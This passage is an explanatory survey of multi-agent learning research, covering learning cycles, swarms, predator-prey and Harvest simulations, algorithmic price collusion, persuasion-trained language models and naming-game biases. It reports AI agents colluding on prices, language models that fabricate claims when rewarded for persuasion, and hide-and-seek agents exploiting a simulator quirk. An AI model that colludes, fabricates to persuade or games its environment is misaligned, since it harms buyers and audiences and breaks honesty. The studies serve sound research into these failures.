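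If half the drivers take road A one day, that is too many, and some switch. In the model, the share on A falls to 45% the next day if drivers learn slowly (speed 1). If they learn fast (speed 20), it falls to 2%, and because A is then nearly empty, 84% take it the day after. Bielawski and colleagues proved that the population always settles if everyone learns slowly enough, and that it becomes chaotic if everyone learns fast enough and the two roads differ. In either case, the long-run average share on A is 30%.

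Drivers can face longer delays even when the average share on A is correct. If the share alternated between 10% and 50%, it would still average 30%, but the average driver's delay would be 0.25 instead of 0.21. The extra delay equals the average squared distance of the share from 30%, so it can't be detected from average traffic alone.

Forgetting can damp the cycles. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each step of Galla and Farmer's rule multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium, measured in the log odds of playing heads, by about √((1 − α)² + β²). If β is 0.25 and nobody forgets (α = 0), the distance grows by 3% per step. If players forget a tenth of their scores at each step (α = 0.1), it shrinks by 7%. Forgetting pulls players towards using all moves equally, which is the equilibrium in matching pennies. In other games, it can make them settle away from the equilibrium.

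Other changes to the learning rule have a similar effect. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) found that occasional mistakes in learning can suppress chaos and lead players to the equilibrium. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent that anticipated several steps of the others' learning helped the group reach an otherwise unstable equilibrium.

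### Imitators that act as one learner

A population can also learn in an orderly way when each member learns little. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, proved that a very large population of imitators changes in the same way as one agent learning by trial and error. Suppose half a swarm of bees favours nest site A, with quality 0.8, and half favours B, with quality 0.4. Each bee picks another at random and adopts its site with a probability equal to that site's quality. A quarter of the swarm favours B and picks a bee that favours A, and 80% of those switch. Another quarter favours A and picks a bee that favours B, and 40% of those switch. So 20% of the swarm moves to A and 10% moves to B, which raises A's share from 50% to 60%.

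Suppose a single agent chooses each site half the time. After trying a site and receiving a reward *r*, it moves that site's probability a fraction *r* of the way towards 1. Trying A adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to A's probability, and trying B subtracts 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The average change is again +0.1, as the replicator equation predicts.

Real bees dance longer for better sites, and in a simplified model each bee copies the first dance it meets. Site A's share then rises to 67% in one step, although no bee compares the two sites. In simulations with ten sites, 500 scouts were enough for the swarm to follow the equation closely and find the best site. Much smaller swarms often agreed on a worse one. Agents that only imitate cannot return to a site once its last supporter has left, even if it later becomes the best.

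The swarm behaves well partly because the quality of a nest site does not depend on the bees' choices. Soma and colleagues note that if several populations interact, each acts as a single learner and their equations become coupled. Two swarms playing matching pennies would therefore keep changing their strategies in response to each other, just as Row and Column do.

### Particles with neural networks

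All these learners adjust a short list of probabilities. In *Emergent interactions lead to collective frustration in robotic matter*, Bektas, Alsina and Rulands (2025) instead gave each of 200 simulated particles its own small neural network. The particles occupied sites on a ring. Each observed the 21 sites around it and hopped left or right, receiving a large penalty for landing on an occupied site and a small reward otherwise. Each network learned from its own particle's paths over up to five million episodes.

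With fewer than 0.3 particles per site, the particles ended up moving in the same direction, and rewards rose to the best level. In denser systems, they split into two groups moving in opposite directions. The split was closer to even than independent coin tosses would produce. Rewards rose at first, then fell at about the time the groups formed, roughly 30,000 episodes in, and the system stayed stuck in this worse state, which physicists call frustration.

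Bektas and colleagues trace the split to how each particle values future rewards. A particle that stays close to the same neighbour risks repeated collisions, so it does better moving at a different velocity from the particles around it. In a crowd this effect outweighs simple repulsion, and the particles split. Equations with only these two forces reproduced both the common direction at low density and the even split at high density. The result resembles a social dilemma.

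Training passed through long, stable periods separated by fairly sudden changes, when the networks began to distinguish more kinds of surroundings. In the dense systems, four types of particle eventually appeared, two for each direction of motion. The researchers found no simple rule that separated the two types moving the same way. After 10,000 episodes, rewards were rising but there was still no sign of the split.

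### From small games to large neural networks

Neural networks of any size also face the moving target, because it comes from agents affecting one another's rewards and not from a particular learning rule. Cycling also occurs, at least in part. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, report that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards higher reward, often become unstable or cycle when several agents use them. They added a term to the reward that guides each agent towards the solution of a simpler approximate game. They proved that, for one class of games, this makes learning converge to an approximate equilibrium from nearby starting points. It also steadied training in simulations of vehicle convoys and six-player basketball.

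The numerical thresholds are much less likely to carry over. The replicator equation is a mean-field model, which tracks only the share of each action in an infinitely large population. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that it omits random exploration, learning from the agent's own estimates, and the neural network itself. A network update for one situation can also change behaviour in others, whereas the replicator equation adjusts each action separately. Noise can also push a small group away from an equilibrium that is stable under the equation. Rudd-Jones and colleagues therefore propose tracking each agent's parameters during actual training runs and testing them for cycles, chaos and sensitivity to settings.

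The particle model is closer to such systems, but its networks have only 10, 5 and 2 neurons in the layers after the input. Versions with up to five layers behaved much the same, which is some reassurance. However, a large language model has billions of parameters and starts with weights trained on human text instead of random ones. If its weights stay fixed after release, it adapts to other agents only through what it reads, and none of these equations describes that kind of learning.

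## Simulations of agents trained by reinforcement learning

Beyond small games, the equations that describe many agents learning at once soon become too hard to solve. Researchers therefore train agents in a simulated world and measure what the group does.

1. Researchers write the environment, a program that holds the state of a small world and works out what each combination of actions does to it.
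2. They decide what each agent observes, usually only its surroundings, and which actions it can take.
3. They set each agent's reward.
4. They choose a learning algorithm and run thousands of episodes, each a fresh start of the same world, while the policies change.
5. They repeat the training with different random seeds. A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so a pattern that appears with only one seed may be an accident.
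6. They measure the group, for instance how close together its members stay, because rewards alone may not reveal what the group is doing.
7. They look for the cause of a pattern. In an ablation, they remove one part, such as an observation, and usually retrain. In a probe, they stop the learning and test the finished policies in situations of their own choosing.

Most of the disputes over the results below concern the last step.

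### Predators and prey

In *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, Li, Li and Zhao (2023) trained three predators and ten prey in a square arena two metres wide. In the main version, an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the opposite side. Each agent observes its own motion and the positions and headings of up to six predators and six prey, and chooses how hard to accelerate and how fast to turn. For each time step in which a predator touches a prey, the predator gets +1 and the prey gets −1, but the prey stays in the simulation.

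At first the prey moved at random, but after 2,000 episodes they moved in flocks. The average distance from a prey to its nearest neighbour fell only from 22% to 19% of the largest possible distance, but alignment changed more. The researchers measured alignment by the cosine of half the angle between the headings of a prey and its nearest neighbour, which is 1 if they head the same way, 0 if they head in opposite directions and 0.64 on average for random headings. It rose from 0.65 to 0.82, and to about 0.96 once flocks had formed within an episode.

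The researchers removed the predators after training to test whether the prey were flocking or only heading the same way because they were fleeing the same predator. The prey still aligned, but prey that had trained without predators did not.

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated how the prey's policy produces this behaviour. They retrained the prey with some observations hidden and tested them on 20 random seeds. Prey that could not observe each other's headings still aligned, but prey that could not observe relative positions lost all coordination. This is surprising because in some classic flocking models each simulated bird copies its neighbours' headings.

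Their main tool is the agent response map, which shows the policy at a single moment. The program places a virtual prey at one point in the arena, calculates what it would observe there, feeds this to the trained network and records how fast the network would make it turn. It repeats this across the arena and colours each point by the turning rate. The real agents cannot observe the virtual prey, so the measurement does not disturb the group.

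The colours change abruptly along the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the arena into regions according to which predator is nearest. A point on the boundary is equally far from its two nearest predators. If one predator waits at the left edge of a field and another at the right edge, prey in each half flee from the nearer predator and meet on the middle line. In the simulation, prey converged on the boundary, moved along it and followed it when the predators moved. They settled about 0.05 units from it, compared with about 0.10 for three classic flocking models.

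Mi and colleagues call the boundary the prey's desired target. That may be an overstatement, since almost any agent that flees its nearest predator would end up near this line. A comparison with prey that simply flee would have been more informative. The boundary also explains where prey gather better than it explains why neighbours travel the same way, because prey can follow a line in either direction.

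At each step, both studies also subtract 0.01 times the agent's acceleration and 0.1 times its turning rate from the reward, to imitate the energy that movement takes. Li and colleagues' settings suggest that this penalty is large, although they call it decorative. A step lasts 0.1 seconds, so a prey turning at the maximum rate of 0.5 radians per second turns 0.05 radians per step. If the penalty uses the same units as the equations of motion, the prey loses 0.05 per step, or 1 in total for turning through one radian (about 57 degrees). That equals the penalty for a full step of contact with a predator. For a U-turn, the prey loses about 3.

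The turning penalty alone does not produce flocks, since prey trained without predators did not flock. But neither study trained prey with predators and no penalty. Survival may be enough, as the 2023 paper's title states, or flocks may last only because the penalty discourages prey from turning away from their neighbours. Retraining with the penalty at 0, 0.05 and 0.1 would help settle this. Acceleration seems to matter less, because prey that Mi and colleagues forced to accelerate fully at all times still formed compact groups.

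In a walled arena, prey swirled, or circled together, when touching a wall reduced their reward by 0.1. Without that penalty, they flocked much as before but bunched up along the walls instead of circling. Swirling therefore depends on the penalty, even though the penalty is only for touching walls.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment of 2019 is the best-known earlier example of competition between learning teams. Hiders got +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers got the reverse. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, then the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, and then the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. The seekers then learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, which worked only because of a quirk in the simulated physics. Neither team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.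 As in matching pennies, each side's learning changed the other side's problem, but here it produced new tactics instead of a repeating cycle.

### The Harvest game

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a version of the fish-pond dilemma, now often called Harvest, in which twelve agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. The chance that an empty spot regrows its apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 10% if there are more than four, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. A patch stripped of all its apples therefore stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

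Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam does not directly affect any agent's reward.

On a small map, a lone agent learned to harvest sustainably. The group went through three phases:

- **Exploration.** For about 900 episodes, agents wandered around and gradually got better at finding apples, which remained plentiful.
- **Depletion.** They then became so efficient that at the worst point they had stripped the map about halfway through each episode. They collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
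- **Recovery.** From about episode 1,500, the harvest grew again until it slightly exceeded its original level.

Much of the recovery came from fighting, although it looks like restraint. Agents learned to hit rivals with the beam when apples were scarce, and later also when apples were more plentiful. An agent that takes ten hits in an episode misses 250 of the 1,000 steps. If this happens to every agent, only nine of the twelve are harvesting at any time on average, so the apples have time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode.

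Perolat and colleagues tracked these changes using four measures. In the table, *N* is the number of agents, *T* the number of steps, *R* an agent's total reward and *t* the average step at which it collects an apple. The example has two agents and ten steps. The first agent collects six apples, at steps 1 to 6. The second loses four steps to the beam and collects two apples, at steps 8 and 10.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
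|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | sum of all *R* / *T* | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Equality | 1 − Gini coefficient of the agents' *R* | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Sustainability | sum of all *t* / *N* | (3.5 + 9)/2 = 6.25 |
| Peace | (*N* × *T* − agent-steps lost to the beam) / *T* | (20 − 4)/10 = 1.6 |

Researchers average each measure over many episodes. Peace is the average number of agents in play, and some later studies divide it by *N* to get a scale from 0 to 1. If agents pick apples at a steady rate throughout an episode of 1,000 steps, sustainability is about 500. If they pick at a steady rate but the apples run out halfway, it is about 250. During the recovery, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell, a difference that would not have been visible in a single score.

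The shape of the map affected equality among the agents. Where walls left each orchard with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time, but on open maps learning first gave no such advantage. The beam also created a social dilemma. In a version where some agents used the beam and others never did, an agent late in training got more reward by using it, whatever the others did, but the group collected the most when seven of the twelve agents never used it.

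The same reward can lead to different outcomes under different learning algorithms. Perolat and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action and keeps learning from stored experience. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the earlier results with this method, though in only one run. They then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that learns only from recent behaviour. The PPO agents used up the apples and never recovered, whatever settings the researchers tried, until they replaced the original reward with a learned one. The researchers suggest that once every agent is greedy, PPO has only greedy behaviour to learn from.

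### Sellers that learn their prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained two simulated sellers of similar products whose only reward was profit. Each unit costs a seller 1. The competitive price, meaning the equilibrium if they set prices only once, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Under the simulation's demand formula, each seller earns 0.34 per period if both charge 1.92, and 0.22 if both charge 1.47. If one cuts its price to 1.70 while the other stays at 1.92, it earns 0.41 and the other earns 0.22. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, though buyers benefit if the sellers fail to keep prices high.

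The sellers used basic Q-learning, which needs no neural network. Each seller keeps a table with an estimate of the total future profit from each of 15 prices in each of 225 situations, where a situation is the pair of prices in the previous period. After every period it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight given to future profit. If α is 0.15, the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best next estimate is 6, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15. A seller often picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

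At typical settings, the sellers took about 850,000 periods to settle. Depending on the settings, they gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, although they could communicate only through prices. With four sellers, they still gained 56%.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for one period. The other seller responded by cutting its own price by about 13% from a typical 1.78, and both prices recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first seller lost more in the price war than it had gained from its cut. Sellers that had no memory, or that gave the future little weight, priced much closer to the competitive level, as one would expect if the threat of retaliation keeps prices high.

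Calvano and colleagues checked whether prices stayed high because the sellers had failed to learn that undercutting pays. At their main settings, about half the sessions ended with neither seller able to gain by changing strategy. In the others, the possible gain was usually tiny.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and again found high prices and a price war after a forced cut. They then stopped the learning and tested the resulting strategies. When they forced a seller to raise its price, the rival usually cut its own price in that case too. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so those pairs would have recovered from any disturbance.

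Neither result rules out punishment, because a strategy could punish any departure from the usual price. Punishment is harder to reconcile with a third result, that the best possible plan of price changes raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. A one-period cut did lose money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would predict. The sellers never found the more profitable plan because they had stopped experimenting. Shorter training explains only part of the gain, which was still 10.4% in five pairs that trained until their strategies were stable.

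Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired sellers whose programs had not trained against each other. Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The high prices thus depended on the particular pair, and replacing one seller's program could lower them for a while. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired sellers that kept learning, profits fell sharply but then partly recovered.

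In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a newer algorithm that could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks if sellers changed prices every minute. Slow learning had once seemed to be a safeguard against collusion, since learning that took 850,000 periods would last about 19 months at that pace. In 36% of the simulations, sellers learned punishments that made one-period price cuts unprofitable. In the rest, a cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

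Sellers can end up charging high prices even when they are not sophisticated enough to punish each other. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), each seller fits a faulty model of demand to its data and charges the price that looks best under that model, and prices can end up above the competitive level. The model may, for example, ignore competitors, which makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are.

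Many other algorithms do compete. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard ones in all 28 possible pairings, with sellers offering identical goods. After ten million periods, 25 pairings had reached competitive prices. Agents trained with PPO depleted the apples in Harvest, but here two PPO sellers competed and kept prices low. In both cases, the agents learned to do what benefits each of them in the short run, though two environments are too few to establish a general tendency.

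### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without training in the market, by reading past prices and sales. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told language models acting as sellers to maximise long-run profit and gave no hint that they should collude. Pairs of these sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to those of a monopoly when the instructions put extra emphasis on long-run profit. Prices were lower, but still above competitive, when the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales.

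To test whether the models' written reasoning affected prices, the researchers rewound sessions and replaced the latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, which raised prices substantially. This is better evidence that the reasoning affected prices than the finding that high-priced sellers wrote more about price wars. The main pricing results also held with the more recent GPT-5.2.

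Prices also depend on how a seller connects the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that models that saw a full record, including the rival's prices, and named one price per period could keep prices high even for identical goods. Models that saw a summary and gave a set of probabilities every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion, which a Q-learning seller cannot take, brought prices close to cost and below the competitive level.

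### Agents that maximise their own influence

The reward need not refer to a specific good, such as apples or profit. One such reward is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's next actions can carry about what it will later observe. If an agent has four possible moves with four distinguishable results, its empowerment is 2 bits. If neighbours jostle it so that only two results can be told apart, its empowerment falls to 1 bit.

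Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, directly calculated the actions that increase empowerment, without reinforcement learning. They first joined two motorised pendulums with an elastic tendon. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the other down. When their strengths were similar, both could stand up together. If one pendulum maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could stand up even when it was otherwise too weak to do so.

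Shah and colleagues then simulated a flock of 125 agents with a built-in tendency to copy their neighbours' headings. With only this tendency, the flock aligned almost completely, and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams that moved in opposite directions, somewhat like the crowded particles with neural networks. Shah and colleagues contrast this with Charlesworth and Turner (2019), whose agents had the closely related aim of keeping as many different future views open as possible but formed a single aligned flock.

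### Sufficient rewards and actual causes

As with Schelling's model, a reward that is sufficient to produce a pattern in a simulation may not be its cause elsewhere, because something else may also be sufficient. In *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012), prey evolved to swarm because many moving targets confused the predator, an effect that the modellers built in. The prey in Li and colleagues' simulation flocked without this effect built in. *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* (2013) lists other benefits that might explain swarming, such as better vigilance and a smaller risk for each member. It adds that many swarming animals reproduce too slowly for experiments to determine which of these benefits is sufficient.

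High prices are similarly hard to explain, because retaliation, incomplete learning and faulty demand models can each cause them. Observing a high price at a petrol station, or reproducing it in a simulation, is not enough to identify the cause. That requires evidence from the real system. For example, if prices are high because two stations' programs have adapted to each other, they should fall when one station changes its software and recover only after a period of relearning. If both stations use the same faulty demand model, replacing one station's copy with another copy of that model should make little difference.

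Simulations are better for refuting claims that something is necessary, because one counterexample is enough. The prey that aligned without observing each other's headings show that flocking does not require agents to copy headings. The Q-learning sellers show that prices can stay above the competitive level without sellers making an agreement or exchanging messages.

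## Controlled experiments with language-model agents

A Q-learning seller starts with no knowledge of the market, so its later behaviour must come from its training there. A language-model agent, however, starts with habits from its training text. When a group of these agents shows a pattern, researchers need to find out whether interaction produced it or whether each agent would have behaved the same way alone. Experiments on persuasion, word choice and a scarce resource differ widely in how well they can distinguish these two explanations.

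### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to sell products, win votes and attract likes. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A model with about 8 billion parameters, either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, read a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. Its instructions were to be persuasive but stay true to the source.
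2. It wrote two competing messages, each after some written reasoning.
3. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members. Each had a persona, which is a text description of a person for the model to act out. Each commented on both messages and chose one.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the writing model on the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning behind it. This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
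5. The trained and untrained models wrote messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and the simulated audience chose between them.
6. GPT-4o checked each message for misconduct.

After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time. Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved, winning 50.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before training, after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) and after text feedback (TFB).

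| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
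| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten combinations of model and problem got worse. The most quoted result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of social media posts, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular. El and Zou average the relative changes and report a 71% increase across models and methods. The average share of posts containing disinformation rose much less, from 4.7% before training to 5.2% after text feedback.

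Some of the other changes are too small to distinguish from noise. The 14% increase in misrepresentation by Llama amounts to three or four more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of them, a spread larger than the increase.

The checks are also narrow. The disinformation check flags a message only if it contains numbers or other quantitative claims that are missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The check would miss a false claim without numbers, and it would flag a correct number that the model had learned elsewhere. People who labelled 100 of the messages mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten that they considered unsafe encouragement.

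Because the example audience personas are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The trained models again won more often, and populism and misrepresentation again rose, by 19% and 18% on average. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Disinformation on social media rose only for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three cases, so models can become more popular without inventing more numbers.

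The second experiment also shows roughly how noisy the measurements are. The writing instructions did not mention the audience, so the untrained models should have scored about the same both times. Untrained Qwen scored 1.66% for social media disinformation in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, while untrained Llama scored 7.78% and 5.86%. Most of Llama's apparent improvement could therefore be chance. Qwen scored 4.79% after text feedback with both audiences, well above either of its starting scores.

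El and Zou also asked 38 people to choose between pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. The statistical test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person judged about 25 products. The human check covered only Llama's sales pitches, where misrepresentation had hardly changed. The result therefore suggests that training on a simulated audience can make a model more appealing to real people, but it doesn't show whether real people reward fabrication.

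### One model adapting to an audience

In El and Zou's experiment, one model adapts to a fixed audience. The competing message in training comes from the same model, and no second learner responds to what the first has learned. The increase in fabricated numbers is therefore not emergent group behaviour, although El and Zou describe their result as a race to the bottom between competitors. In the clickbait game, by contrast, each creator's tricks affect how many tricks the others need to win.

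*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a replication, though it has no competitor. The experiment used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A model playing the prosecutor sent three messages to a model playing a juror. After each message, the juror reported its probability of voting to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the overall rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence in the record, so inventions are easier to spot than in an open-ended sales pitch.

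After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the prosecutor invented more than six claims per case, up from about one, when facing a juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%. A model with 4 billion parameters raised the juror's probability by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49. The trained models also invented more claims when persuading someone to view a house or follow nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

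Wei and colleagues found that false information, misrepresentation and honest logical arguments were all among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror, and the reward did not distinguish the honest tactics from the dishonest ones. The same model played the juror and checked the prosecutor's tactics, so both roles may share blind spots. Still, the experiment shows that a reward for persuasion alone can sharply increase fabrication, even without a rival.

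Fine-tuning itself may explain part of El and Zou's result. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became less truthful, but models fine-tuned on the same amount of text from Reddit declined about as much. El and Zou report no comparable control, such as a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages instead of winning ones, so one can't tell how much of the change comes from the audience's choices.

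### Agreeing on a word

In the naming game, pairs of agents try to choose the same word without consulting each other. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model, play it with letters of the alphabet. Two randomly chosen agents played at each step, and each gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The points appeared only in the agents' prompts and were not used to train the models. Each prompt also listed the agent's last five interactions, but did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger group.

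Groups running on three of the four models agreed on one of ten letters within 15 rounds, while groups running on the oldest model took longer. No agent had a reason to seek agreement across the whole group. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when choosing without any history.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the source of this bias by limiting the choice to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time on its first choice and 48.7% on its second, showing no statistically significant preference either time. Agents nearly always repeated their letter after matching their partner and nearly always switched to their partner's letter after failing to match.

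By the third choice, M's share of choices had risen to 56.3%. Nearly four-fifths of this shift came from agents that had failed twice, playing a different option each time. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. For an unbiased model, these two percentages would be equal. A test without any history could not have revealed this shift.

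In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may be repeating what they learned from research papers. They described the game to 14 models and asked about it. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the program discarded an agent's other words after a match, which makes agreement easier.

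In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli note that every model they queried answered as if there were only one partner. If agents followed those answers and always stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree.

The objection weakens the claim that agreement arises spontaneously, since a model that recognises the game can largely infer how to play it. It has less force against the collective bias, because knowing that players converge does not indicate whether to converge on Q or M. The complaint about discarded words does not apply to the follow-up study, whose agents forget only their oldest interactions.

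### Group size

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents in groups made up of copies of a single model. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, which they call Qwen) and eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she". Running a million copies would be far too expensive, so they prompted each model in advance for its probability of choosing each word after every possible history.

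With two words, one interaction has four possible results, so a memory of up to five interactions can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. A table of 1,365 probabilities then replaces the model, so a computer can simulate very large groups. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, gives the range as two to a million agents. In the 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues compared the table with the model's live answers for 64 histories and found a significant difference in four, about as many as would be expected by chance.

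Interaction changed individual preferences in three ways:

- **Amplification.** Agents that slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" more often than a single agent did.
- **Creation.** Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Agents that preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that usually settled on "gay".

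These examples come from groups of 24 agents running on Llama or GPT-4o. The direction of the bias often depended on the model. All four models had nearly the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 59.9% with three agents to 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". The reversal towards "gay" in Llama groups appeared only with six or more agents.

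Chance matters less in large groups because individual variation averages out. If agents with no preference choose between two words, the share choosing one of them typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by only half a point in a group of 10,000. A small group can therefore agree on a word that happened to be chosen more often early on, whereas in a large group a small, consistent bias in the agents' responses has time to determine which word they agree on.

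### The mean-field equation

Flint and colleagues describe an infinitely large group with a mean-field equation:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

- *x*ₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and d*x*ₖ/d*t* is how fast that share changes. A unit of time is long enough for each agent to have one interaction on average.
- −*x*ₖ is the outflow. An interaction changes an agent's memory, so the equation first removes every agent from its current state.
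- *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ is the chance that an agent in state *i* meets one in state *j*.
- *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that this meeting leaves the first agent in state *k*. It comes from the table of probabilities. If the new memory requires the first agent to choose word A and the second to choose word B, for example, it equals the first agent's chance of choosing A times the second's chance of choosing B.
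- The two sums add up the inflow to state *k* from every possible meeting. An agent whose memory stays the same counts in both the outflow and the inflow, so the two cancel.

A simpler case shows how one equation can produce all three kinds of bias. Suppose agents remember only their last interaction. After a match, they repeat their word. After a mismatch, agents that chose B switch to A 90% of the time, while agents that chose A switch to B 80% of the time.

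Let *s* be the share of all choices that are A. In a random meeting, both agents choose A with probability *s*². A given agent chooses A and meets B with probability *s*(1 − *s*), and the chance of the opposite is the same. The rate of change of *s* is therefore

−*s* + *s*² + 0.2 × *s*(1 − *s*) + 0.9 × *s*(1 − *s*) = 0.1 × *s*(1 − *s*)

This is the replicator equation again, with an advantage of 0.1 for A, so A's share grows as long as both words are in use. The group creates a bias toward A if agents choose it half the time at first, and amplifies their existing bias if they start at 60%. If they start at 40%, the group reverses their preference for B, and after about 50 interactions per agent, 99% of choices are A.

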